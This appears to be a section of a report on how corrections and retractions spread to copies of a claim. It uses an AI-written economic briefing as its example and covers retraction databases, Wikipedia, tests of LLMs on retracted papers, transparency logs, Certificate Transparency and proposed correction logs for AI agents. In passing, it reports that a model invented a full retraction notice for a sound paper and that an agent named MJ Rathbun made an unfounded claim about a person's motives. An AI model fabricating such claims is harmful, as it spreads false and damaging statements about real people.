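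VITALITY also lacks a comparison showing how often results would change if the same number of sound trials were removed at random. Removing even a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result. Results changed direction about as often when the retraction had nothing to do with the data (8.0%) as when the data were the problem (8.5%). This suggests that some of the change comes from having fewer trials rather than from removing false ones.

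Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials they used. Their authors could have avoided the problem by checking a list of retractions. The other 523 were published before any of their trials had been retracted, so checking at the time would not have helped, and someone has to revisit them.

Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews, has started to do that. It had produced 19 of the 68 worst-affected reviews. It now tags retracted trials in its database and matches them to its published reviews. It then contacts each review's authors and adds a note to tell readers that the review includes a retracted study and that someone is assessing the effect. The note reaches readers even if the authors never reply. Avenell and colleagues had recommended a similar mark, which would stay on the affected publication until its authors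 resolved the problem.

Cochrane's advisers could not agree on when a review that includes a retracted study should itself be retracted. Some thought it was enough for 15% of the data to come from the retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and some thought that including a retracted study would rarely be reason enough on its own. Cochrane now decides case by case.

Cochrane can add these notes because it publishes the reviews. The briefing's operator can't add a note to somebody else's newsletter, and may not know that the analyst's spreadsheet exists.

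## Do corrections reach the copies, and the AI systems that read them?

When the briefing's operator posts the correction on day nine, the newsletter, the analyst's spreadsheet and the other AI system's saved page all still contain 4.1%. The newsletter may link to the briefing, where a reader can find the notice. The spreadsheet cell contains only the number, with no source. The other AI system saved the page before the notice was posted, so its copy doesn't include it.

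When a journal retracts a scientific paper, the news often doesn't reach copies of the paper elsewhere. Papers ought to be an easier case, because most recent ones have a DOI, a permanent identifier that stays the same wherever the paper appears, and several databases track retractions.

### Copies without labels

In *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023), Shepperd and Yousefi looked for every online version of 120 retracted papers. The median paper had three versions and one had 18, some of them in university archives or on preprint sites that the publisher doesn't control. Only 98 of the 120 had a clear retraction label on at least one version. The full text of five papers was no longer available, which may explain a few of the other 22.

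Publishers don't always label their own copies either. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* checked 151 retracted papers on publishers' websites and eight other services in the summer of 2023. On the publishers' sites, more than 10% of the article records and more than 20% of the full texts had no retraction label. Two research databases, Dimensions and Scite, did much better, labeling 97.3% and 95.8% of the records they held. Google Scholar and the pirate site Sci-Hub did worse.

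Publishers had put the retraction in the title of only 74 of the 151 papers. Google Scholar and Web of Science, a subscription database, were more likely to label these papers as retracted than the rest, probably because anyone who copies the title also copies the warning. But after retraction, scientists cited both groups about equally often. The median was only one citation per paper in each group, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

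Someone who checks a database for retractions can still get the wrong answer. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared four large databases and found 10,512 items, 21% of the total, that at least one database listed as retracted and another did not. Scopus, which many universities subscribe to, lacked the retraction for 32% of the items it covered. Some of the disagreement comes from muddled records rather than missed retractions. Of 201 items the researchers checked by hand, 59 were retraction notices, which are valid documents.

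The most reliable method in the ophthalmology study was to check the papers a scientist had already saved. Zotero and EndNote, programs that store references, compare a user's library with the Retraction Watch database and warn the user about any matches. They would have flagged all 151 papers, regardless of how the website labeled them.

### Four years on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to study copied errors because it keeps old versions of its articles public. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, searched 824,079 versions of 900 English articles to find out when editors had cited papers that are now retracted, and how long the citations stayed without a warning.

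Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers. In 28.4% of cases, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of these before the journal retracted the paper, when they could not have known, and 237 afterwards. They suspect that some of the later editors used a PDF saved before the retraction, or copied the reference from another work without opening the paper.

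A citation counted as repaired if an editor removed it or added a warning to the main text, where an ordinary reader would see it. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the citations and added warnings to 103, which left 278 unrepaired. The median time to repair was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, from the first day that the article cited an already retracted paper. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and 1,846 in the health sciences, where a reader might act on a false claim about a treatment.

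RetractionBot is a program that finds retracted papers cited on Wikipedia and adds a notice to the list of references. Editors repaired citations flagged by the bot at 2.34 times the rate of comparable unflagged citations, the strongest association in the analysis. They were also quicker to deal with free-to-read papers and slower with heavily cited ones, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge a source that looked authoritative. The number of people who had worked on an article made no detectable difference.

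The bot may not have caused all of the improvement, since the citations it flagged weren't chosen at random. Editors may have become more alert to retractions for other reasons while it was running. However, the 3.68-year figure overstates how long readers went without any warning, because the bot's notice didn't count as a repair. The bot flagged 59% of the citations at some point before editors repaired them or the study ended, and readers who then checked the references in those articles would have seen the notice.

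These delays suggest that a complete public history is not enough to get errors fixed promptly. Wikipedia's history is about as open as a record can be, and Shi and colleagues could use it to date the repairs. But it lists only changes to Wikipedia, and the event that made the sentence unreliable happened at a journal. Until a person or a program records that event in the article, editors will see nothing unusual in its history.

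### What publishers agreed to do

In June 2024, NISO, a US non-profit that sets technical standards for publishers and libraries, approved a common procedure for announcing retractions. The procedure, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), leaves the decision to retract to the journals and covers the steps that follow.

| Who | What CREC asks them to do |
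|---|---|
| Publisher | Put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title and a watermark on the PDF. Publish a notice that is free to read and gives the reason where possible. Link the paper to the notice and the notice to the paper. Send the new status to every database that received the original. |
| Databases and search services | Update their own records, link to the notice, and include the label in search results and in any reference that a user downloads. |
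| Author | Consider whether to tell archives, preprint sites and others that hold a copy. |

The colon after "RETRACTED" is there so that people and software can distinguish a retracted paper from an article about, for example, retracted teeth. Publishers also send the status in machine-readable fields that give the date of the retraction and the DOI of the notice. A database can then update its page for the paper without anyone there reading the notice.

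The plan is weakest for copies that publishers don't control. CREC's table of responsibilities lists telling archives and preprint sites as the authors' job, but its main text recommends that publishers do it where feasible, so each may leave it to the other. An author who invented the data has little reason to help. According to Bakker (2024), in *Introducing the NISO Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, librarians used to keep lists of retracted papers at the reference desk and mark the retractions on the printed copies. This worked because each library looked after its own shelves, but nobody looks after all the copies when a paper has 18 versions online.

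CREC also leaves out ordinary corrections, such as a fix to one wrong figure like the 4.1%, though NISO suggests that some of the same coded fields could be useful for them. It has no solution for a journal that has closed and left no one responsible for its papers. An AI agent whose operator has abandoned it would pose the same problem.

It isn't clear how many publishers follow the procedure, which is voluntary. The group that wrote it included people from Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, which is encouraging. In undated slides, Bakker, who co-chaired the group, lists promoting adoption as work still to be done. When CREC won a publishing industry award in May 2026, NISO (2026) said it hoped for "even wider adoption", but neither source gives a count. A researcher could measure adoption by repeating the ophthalmology check on papers retracted since 2024 and seeing whether more than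 half now have the label in their titles.

### What models remember about retractions

Training an AI model on a page makes a different kind of copy. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers and usually doesn't store a page that somebody could correct or attach a notice to. If the page changes later, the change reaches the model only through further training or when the model looks it up.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a web connection. The test used 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

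GPT OSS 120B failed to identify 82% of the retracted papers, Gemma 3 27B missed 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B missed 88%. These were famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

They had picked up some information about retractions, though. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced fewer than one such match. Given titles and abstracts of papers that had not been retracted, they gave only 28 wrong answers and 48,803 right ones.

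When a model wrongly cleared a paper, its stated reason was often that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. It seems to have searched the text in front of it instead of recalling what it had learned in training. If so, a label in the text should help, and there is a little evidence that it does. Three retracted papers were included in the comparison set by accident, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Models given the full text of these papers got eight of nine answers right. Three papers is a small sample, but the label that CREC recommends for people appears to work for models too.

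Without a label, a model can't reliably tell from a paper's quality whether it has been retracted. When Thelwall asked the same models to look for clear errors in the comparison papers, they reported errors in most of those papers, and Gemma did so in at least 97% of its answers for every journal. Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* reports that in an earlier test, ChatGPT 4o-mini instead failed to recognise serious mistakes in a set of 217 articles, most of them retracted.

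The models' explanations were even less reliable than their yes-or-no answers. For one sound mathematics paper, a model invented a full retraction notice with a journal, a partial DOI and an accusation of plagiarism. An agent that copied this into a correction record would publish a false and damaging claim about real people. Before posting a retraction, the operator should have ordinary software confirm that the notice exists.

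### Systems that can look it up

An agent with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not do so. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without noting the retractions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a copy of the results.

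Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources to its search engine. In August it cited only five of the same papers, according to an extract from the report posted on beSpacific, a research blog. Consensus's cofounder blamed the earlier result on poor data.

Even when a company's database records retractions, its AI assistant may not mention them. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked a range of tools about a well-publicised retracted paper on mentoring in science. The "deep research" modes of several general chatbots, which search the web at length before answering, flagged the retraction. Scite's assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction, although Scite's database had labelled nearly all the retracted papers in the ophthalmology study. This is very limited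 evidence, since the test covered only one paper.

In a larger test, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tried nine free AI tools on retracted articles, and none could consistently identify or exclude them. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 8 of 15 results fully correct. Consensus had none, so its better score in August may not carry over to other papers and questions. A study of 21 chatbots also found that asking the same question twice can produce different answers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

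Today's agents may well do better, since they are more capable than the systems in these tests and search more thoroughly. But even a very capable agent can be misled if it opens an unlabelled copy and has no reason to look for another. It should therefore check the status of every source it relies on, including those that look fine.

### The agent's own notes

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so the agent that wrote the briefing may have a copy of the error in its own notes. There seems to be no published test of whether agents stop using a stored fact after someone corrects its source.

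A correction might not reach the agent's own notes. Suppose the agent saves "March unemployment: 4.1%" in its notes on publication day for future comparisons. The operator later corrects the page and adds an entry to the correction record, but doesn't change the notes. A month later, the agent finds that unemployment is 1.5%, looks up the previous figure in its notes, and reports a large fall from 4.1% in a new briefing, which spreads the error to new readers.

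Replacing the number in the notes may not be enough. The agent may also have saved a conclusion based on it, such as "the job market is weak", which a search for "4.1" won't find. For the operator to trace such conclusions, the agent would have to save each note's sources, including any earlier notes it used. The operator could then delete everything that depended on the false figure or have the agent work it out again.

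The operator controls these notes, unlike the newsletter or the spreadsheet, and so has little excuse for leaving them wrong. An operator could test the process by giving an agent a false figure in a trial run, correcting it through the normal procedure, and checking whether the false figure appears in the next few issues.

### Helping a correction travel

A correction can reach the copies of a claim only if people and software can recognise the claim wherever it appears. DOIs make papers recognisable in this way, and Shi and colleagues could trace only the Wikipedia citations that had one. The briefing's web address is a poor way to identify a figure, because the page contains dozens of figures and its address stays the same when one of them changes. The operator could give each important figure its own permanent identifier, with a link for people to copy along with the number. This would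 help only those who keep the link, and the analyst's spreadsheet would need a source column to hold it.

The identifier should lead to a status that software can read, such as "current", "corrected" or "retracted", with the date and the right figure. The newsletter's publishing software could then check every linked number before an issue goes out, much as Zotero checks a library of papers. NISO warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean that there are no concerns, when the publisher may have been unable to add one. Software should therefore treat a missing status as a reason to check the figure.

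Since many people won't check, the operator should also send the correction to anyone known to have used the figure. That could include email subscribers, customers whose software downloads the briefing, and websites that link to it. The operator may be able to tell from its server logs which AI companies' programs collected the page between publication and day nine. However, a company that receives a correction may have no way to apply it to a model it has already trained.

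*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for science, with databases automatically alerting authors who have already cited a retracted paper. The RetractoBot emails, which were very close to this, made no measurable difference to later citations, whereas RetractionBot's notices on Wikipedia preceded much faster repairs. The two studies measured different things, but a notice on the page has the advantage that whoever works on the page next can see it. For the 4.1%, this would mean asking the newsletter's writer to put a correction on the page that quoted it, as well as in the next issue.

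## How can a log show that nothing was deleted?

Catching a silent revision usually takes a saved copy of the old page, which few people have. A transparency log is a public, append-only log that outsiders can check without a full copy. They save a short signed code and later use it to confirm that nobody has altered or removed the entries it covers. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes these logs as a way to make centralised systems accountable. Readers still depend on the log's operator, but the operator can't rewrite the log without leaving evidence.

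### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code, called a hash, that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the text is a single number or a whole book. The same text always has the same hash. Changing 4.1% to 1.4% in the text produces a different hash, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest way to protect a whole list is a hash chain. The operator hashes entry 1, then hashes entry 2 together with the first hash, then entry 3 together with the second hash, and so on, so the newest hash depends on every entry so far. If the operator later edits entry 2, every hash from the second onwards changes, and anyone who kept an original copy of one of those hashes can detect the edit.

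Checking a long chain takes a lot of data, though. Someone who saved the hash when the log had 500,000 entries, and checks again when it has a million, needs a hash for each of the 500,000 new entries to confirm that the old ones are intact. At 32 bytes each, that is 16 megabytes.

### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with far less data. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 6962, specified a version for logs of website certificates.

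Suppose the briefing's operator logs every figure the agent publishes and every correction. After two weeks, the log has eight entries.

| Entry | Added | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publication day | Output grew 0.4% |
| 2 | Publication day | Unemployment is 4.1% |
| 3 | Publication day | Inflation is 2.3% |
| 4 | Publication day | House prices fell 0.6% |
| 5 | Day 7 | Retail sales rose 1.2% |
| 6 | Day 9 | Correction to entry 2: unemployment is 1.4%, not 4.1% |
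| 7 | Day 14 | Exports rose 0.9% |
| 8 | Day 14 | Wages rose 3.1% |

The operator's software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left. In the diagram, H1–4 is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

```
                      H1–8  (root)
               /                  \
           H1–4                    H5–8
         /      \                /      \
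      H1–2      H3–4          H5–6      H7–8
      /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    H1    H2  H3    H4      H5    H6  H7    H8
```

Laurie and colleagues also give a rule for logs that don't have exactly eight entries. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries split into four and three. The shape depends only on the number of entries, so everyone who builds the tree from the same list gets the same root. Before hashing, the software also puts one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without this, someone could try to pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

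After adding entries, the operator signs a short statement that gives the number of entries, the time and the root. This statement, called a signed tree head, is the code that outsiders should save. Because it is signed, the operator can't later deny having issued it.

On publication day the log had four entries, so its root was H1–4. The newsletter's writer saved that day's tree head when quoting the 4.1%.

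### Proving that nothing changed

On day 14 the writer fetches the new tree head, which has eight entries and the root H1–8. To check that the new log extends the old one, the writer requests a consistency proof from the log, which in this case is a single hash, H5–8. The writer's software hashes the saved H1–4 together with H5–8 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries have not changed since publication day.

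Suppose the operator has quietly changed entry 2 from 4.1% to 1.4%. That changes H2, and therefore H1–2, H1–4 and the root. The writer still has the old H1–4, so to satisfy the writer, the operator would have to supply a hash that combines with it to give the new root. But the new root comes from the new H1–4, so the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find. Deleting entry 2 fails for the same reason.

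The operator could instead leave the tree alone and change only the text that readers see. The new text would no longer match H2, and anyone who rebuilt the tree from the published entries would get the wrong root.

One hash is the best case, and it is enough because the old log fills exactly half of the new tree. In Laurie and colleagues' example, going from six entries to seven takes three hashes, and going from three to seven takes four.

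A saved tree head lets readers detect that something in the first four entries has changed, but they can see the old text only if someone has kept copies of the entries.

### Proving that an entry is there

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Take a subscriber who quoted the inflation figure in entry 3 and wants to confirm that the log contains it. The log supplies three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The subscriber's software then takes four steps:

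1. It hashes the text of entry 3 to get H3.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
3. It combines H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
4. It combines H1–4 with H5–8 to get the root, and compares this with the root in the signed tree head.

The subscriber doesn't need to see any other entry. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the longest inclusion proof | Size |
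|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than these figures. For the million-entry log that took 16 megabytes to check as a chain, the proof is at most 672 bytes.

Inclusion proofs would also help if the agent writes each subscriber a separate briefing behind a login, where no archive can save it. A subscriber who has saved an entry, its inclusion proof and the signed tree head can prove to anyone that the operator's log contained it.

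### Two logs for two readers

These proofs have a gap. An operator can run two logs and sign both.

Suppose a large customer considering a subscription to the briefing asks to see its record. The operator builds a second log, in which entry 2 reads 1.4% and entry 6 is an ordinary statistic, and shows the customer only that log. The newsletter's writer still sees the first log, with the error and the correction. In this situation, called a split view, both always receive valid proofs because each log is append-only.

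The trick fails as soon as the two readers compare tree heads. Both tree heads cover eight entries and carry the operator's signature, but their roots differ. Laurie and colleagues call two conflicting tree heads cryptographic proof that the log has misbehaved. If one tree head is older than the other, the readers can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it won't be able to produce.

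RFC 6962 relies on this kind of comparison, which it calls gossip, but leaves the method to a later document. The subscribers of a small briefing probably don't know each other and have no routine for swapping tree heads. A forum discussion of *Building a transparent keyserver* quotes Valsorda as calling this the hard part because a log operator generally can't solve it alone.

His solution is to use witnesses, independent parties that check a log's growth and countersign its state. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed the first eight-entry tree head will therefore refuse to sign the second. The *tlog cosignature* specification describes how readers' software can then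 reject any tree head that too few witnesses have signed.

If readers accept a log signed by any two of five witnesses, the operator can get one version signed by two witnesses and a different version signed by two others, and none of the four will notice a problem. If readers require three signatures, at least one witness has to sign both versions, so the operator needs that witness to cheat. In general, two groups of M witnesses out of N have at least 2M − N members in common. Requiring four signatures raises the minimum overlap to three, but then readers couldn't accept any new entries if two witnesses went offline at once.

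All of this assumes everybody uses the same list of witnesses. If readers trust one set of witnesses and the people who inspect the log trust an entirely separate set, the operator can show each set a different tree, as someone pointed out on the mailing list for Sigsum, another logging system. The briefing's operator therefore shouldn't be the one who tells each reader which witnesses to use.

Witnesses don't need to understand the entries. They check only that new entries were added without changing or removing old ones, so they would countersign a tree head that covers "unemployment is 4.1%" on the same basis as any other.

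### Website certificates

The longest and largest trial of transparency logs has been with website certificates. When a browser connects securely to a website, the site presents a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the site controls its web address. Browsers trust many authorities, and generally any of them can issue a certificate for any site. Someone who obtains a false certificate may be able to impersonate the real site, even if the site's owner has never dealt with the authority that issued it.

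In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which started issuing malicious certificates. Work on public logs began afterwards, according to the Wikipedia article *Certificate Transparency*. In 2012, Google engineers took a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The September 2012 draft by Laurie and colleagues already included both kinds of proof, and RFC 6962 followed in June 2013.

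Certificate Transparency, as the system is called, works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version, called a precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the precertificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the receipts inside the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the receipts when it connects to the site.
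5. Anyone who owns a web address can watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for.

Laurie and colleagues state that interested parties, such as the owners of web addresses, have to spot bad certificates themselves, because the logs don't check for them.

Domain owners and others have found many wrongly issued certificates in the logs. Google's *Certificate Blocklist*, which lists certificates that its Chrome browser refuses, includes a precertificate for google.com that turned up in the logs, issued by the authority Thawte. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, write in *Certificate Transparency* that the logs have revealed problems at a large number of authorities, many of which hadn't known about them.

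A recent case shows what outsiders can learn from the logs. In September 2026 attackers compromised the organisations that run web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the records that direct traffic, which let them pass the authorities' automatic checks and obtain certificates for several Google addresses and for other organisations' sites. Google said in *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) that it had blocked the certificates for its own addresses in Chrome, then used the logs to find and block those for other organisations.

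Google didn't name the addresses, but Domain Brief, a German newsletter about web addresses, looked up the Google ones in the logs and published them with their dates. The authority Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for google.com.gh and youtube.com.gh on 22 September and revoked them on 26 September. It issued those for google.sl on 25 September and google.as on 27 September, and revoked both on 1 October. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that an examination of the logs found 32 unauthorized certificates in all. A correction record should likewise show an inspector what was wrong, when it appeared, and how many days passed before somebody dealt with it.

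### Why almost everyone logs

Certificate authorities had little reason to volunteer for this, because logging takes effort and exposes their mistakes. RFC 6962 anticipated that browsers would eventually refuse certificates that weren't in a log, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs".

Browsers introduced the logging requirement in stages. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, says Google required logging from 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, for which the issuing authority also checks the identity of the organisation behind the site. Chromium's *CT policy* extended the requirement to every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Someone who visits a site without the right receipts now sees a full-page warning instead of the site.

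Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. The receipts must come from at least two log operators, so no single operator can make the browser accept an unlogged certificate. Apple enforces its own list of approved logs, and Firefox and Edge use Chrome's.

The penalty applies even to authorities that mean well. In December 2025, Andrew Ayer, whose company monitors the logs, found that 16 authorities had mishandled a routine change of logs (*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, 2025). Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates, without anyone having to prove bad intent or hold a hearing. Even so, only five of the authorities had fixed the problem by the time Ayer published, a week after his first public warning.

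Until this year, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate to a customer who didn't need it to work in browsers. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closed most of that gap. Since 15 June 2026, an authority that wants Chrome to trust it has had to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate.

Browsers made logging nearly universal by refusing unlogged certificates, but this wouldn't have exposed any bad certificates if nobody had read the logs. Owners of web addresses have a strong reason to read them, since a false certificate could let somebody steal their customers' passwords. They can also pay others to do it. Ayer's company keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents and alerts owners to new certificates for their addresses.

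However, owners don't always notice in time. *Mis-issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 DNS service pose a threat to the Internet* (Ars Technica, 2025) describes certificates that an authority called Fina issued in May 2025 for 1.1.1.1, a service that many devices use to look up websites. The certificates could have let an attacker read those lookups. The public learned of them only in September, when someone posted about them on a discussion forum.

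In his slides for *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda asks of any log what the entries are, who can add them, and who monitors them. The last question is the hardest to answer for the briefing. People misled by a false unemployment figure have much less at stake than a bank whose website someone is impersonating, and none of them owns the figure.

### The system in 2026

ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, in 84 active logs and 115 that are archived or closed to new entries. Each certificate has about four entries on average, largely because certificate authorities send each one to several logs.

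Log operators are replacing the RFC 6962 design with one called Static CT, which changes how people read the logs but lets authorities submit certificates in the same way as before. Almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in early 2027 use Static CT. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and its current list of logs has only the new kind. The official successor to RFC 6962 is RFC 9162 (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*), published in December 2021. Ayer calls it "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with everything already in use.

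The present system also has a weakness that Merkle trees were supposed to remove. A receipt is only a promise to log a certificate, so it doesn't prove that the log contains it. Adding the certificate can take time, up to 24 hours in an example Ayer gives. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* notes that several log operators could collude to issue receipts for a certificate and never log it, and browsers would accept the certificate. Google partly addresses this by taking receipts that browsers have encountered and checking that the logs contain the certificates.

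The next design should close this gap. In *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), Google announced plans for Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority will sign one tree head covering up to millions of certificates, and the certificate a browser receives will essentially be an inclusion proof. An authority then can't issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree. The main motive is to keep certificates small, because signatures that can resist quantum computers are much larger than hashes.

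Google is testing these certificates with Cloudflare and plans to bring in experienced log operators in early 2027 and more authorities later that year. Ristić expects them to be in regular use by roughly the end of 2027 (*Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, 2026). Apple committed to them in September 2026 and added a rule requiring three cosignatures (Ivezic, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, 2026).

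An operator who wants independent witnesses for a correction record today has some to choose from, but none are as well established as the certificate logs. Google runs test witnesses that other logs can try, and transparency.dev describes its production witness as still in preparation.

Software developers use the same technique for the programs they distribute. The Go programming language has a public log of the hashes of published packages, so programmers can check that they received the same version as everyone else. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, keeps a log called Rekor. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* discusses how an attacker who took over Rekor could attempt a split view, and proposes that users reject an entry if any witness returns a different tree head. Developers have also started to build logs for AI models and the actions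 of AI agents.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The logs correctly recorded the attackers' certificates for google.sl, and Google had no reason to think that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong. But the certificates falsely stated that whoever had requested them was entitled to them. Similarly, the briefing's entry 2 will always have a valid inclusion proof, even though unemployment was never 4.1%. If the agent had mistakenly "corrected" a true figure, that entry would pass every check too.

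The operator writes the time on each tree head and could write the wrong one, but can't insert an entry into a part of the log that outsiders have already seen. If a witness countersigned a five-entry tree head on day 8, the operator can't later claim that entry 6, the correction, had been there since day 2. An inspector can therefore date entries more precisely when independent parties save or sign tree heads more often.

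A log can also disappear. Certificate logs are designed to be temporary. Each accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months, and its operator can shut it down once they have all expired. Google keeps copies of many old logs. Valsorda (2025) argued in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* that Google can't do this forever, and built a prototype for storing the logs at the Internet Archive. Anyone who promises a permanent correction record has to say who will pay to store it after the operator stops maintaining it.

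The proofs also stay valid if the briefing's operator logs only corrections and leaves one out. Logging every published statement makes omissions easier to catch, because a reader who sees 4.1% on the page can ask for its inclusion proof and be suspicious if there isn't one. Browsers automatically do a similar check for certificates, and refuse to open a page if it has too few signed receipts from the logs. They don't check the figures in an economic briefing, so the operator can leave one out of the log without losing readers who don't check for themselves.

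## What would a correction log for AI agents contain, and what has been built?

Entry 6 in the briefing's log reads "Correction to entry 2: unemployment is 1.4%, not 4.1%". The newsletter's writer needs little more than that. An inspector would also want to know how long the error went uncorrected, who found it, and whether the operator told the people who had copied it. No log built or proposed so far seems to require all of this, though several cover parts of it.

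### What an entry needs

A fuller version of entry 6 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the briefing |
|---|---|
| Original statement | Issue 12, log entry 2: "Unemployment is 4.1%" |
| Hash of the original | H2, already in the log since publication day |
| What was wrong | The figure doesn't match the official table for March |
| Right version | "Unemployment is 1.4%", with a link to the table |
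| Published | Publication day, 08:00 |
| Discovered | Day 9, 10:20 |
| Corrected | Day 9, 14:05 |
| Found by | A subscriber who checked the table |
| Cause | The agent swapped two digits while drafting; hash of the private log record that shows this |
| Known reuse | One newsletter, which the operator told on day 9; one AI company's program, which collected the page on day 3 |
| Signed by | The operator's key, which the agent can also use |

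A log entry needs both the original sentence and its hash. A reference such as "issue 12, second paragraph" may lead to different words after an edit, while the hash matches only the exact original. People who copied a figure from the sentence need the quotation because nobody can read a hash, and retyping "4.1%" as "4.1 per cent" produces a different one.

The hash is good evidence of the original wording because the operator logged the sentence on publication day, before anyone knew it was false. If the operator had started the log on day nine, the hash would show only what the operator claimed that day about the wording.

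"What was wrong" and "right version" are separate fields because some wrong claims have no correct version to replace them. For example, when MJ Rathbun claimed to know why Scott Shambaugh had rejected its code, the remedy was to withdraw the claim without suggesting another motive.

Recording all three dates shows whether an operator is slow to find errors or slow to fix them. The briefing's error went unnoticed for nine days, and the operator then corrected it in under four hours. An operator who heard about the error on the first morning and waited nine days to fix it would have the same publication and correction dates. The discovery date is also the easiest to fudge, because the log doesn't show when a complaint reached the operator's inbox. The person who complained can dispute a false date, which is one reason to record who found the error, at least by role. Another reason is that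 if outsiders found 19 of an agent's last 20 errors, the operator's own checks probably aren't working.

Readers have to take the stated cause on trust, but the operator can make it checkable later. The private audit trail may hold a record of the agent reading 1.4% and writing 4.1%, and the operator can publish that record's hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about the record, but it lets an auditor who later sees the record confirm that it hasn't changed since day nine.

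The list of known reuse will be incomplete on day nine. Since nobody can edit entry 6, the operator would have to add later discoveries as new entries that refer back to it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes some of these fields. When someone raises a concern about a model in use, the company's log would record when the problem was detected, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up is required. That suits an internal investigation, but outsiders also need the exact wording of the false statement and a list of who reused it, which the proposal doesn't include.

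### The Agent Record

The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) is the most direct proposal for a public log. It describes a registry that keeps a separate append-only log for each agent. Every five minutes, the registry signs a tree head, called a checkpoint, and independent witnesses check and countersign it. An inspector can therefore date an entry to within about five minutes without relying on the registry's clock.

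Agents can register signed claims, each with a subject and supporting evidence. If an agent retracts a claim or another agent disputes it, the registry adds a new entry that refers to the original and must leave the original unchanged. An agent that disputes a claim must also state what would make it withdraw the dispute.

If the briefing's agent had registered "March unemployment is 4.1%" as a claim on publication day, it could have retracted the claim on day nine, and both entries would have stayed on record. Another agent could have disputed the claim on day two, linking to the official table and promising to withdraw the dispute if the statistical office revised its figure to 4.1%.

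The draft requires fewer fields than entry 6 contains. A retraction has to identify its issuer and its target, and the log supplies the date of registration. The text could also include the correct figure, the date the error was discovered, its cause and the list of copies, but these are optional. The draft requires registries to give anyone the checkpoints and proofs, but it doesn't clearly require them to give everyone the text of the entries, which a correction record would also need.

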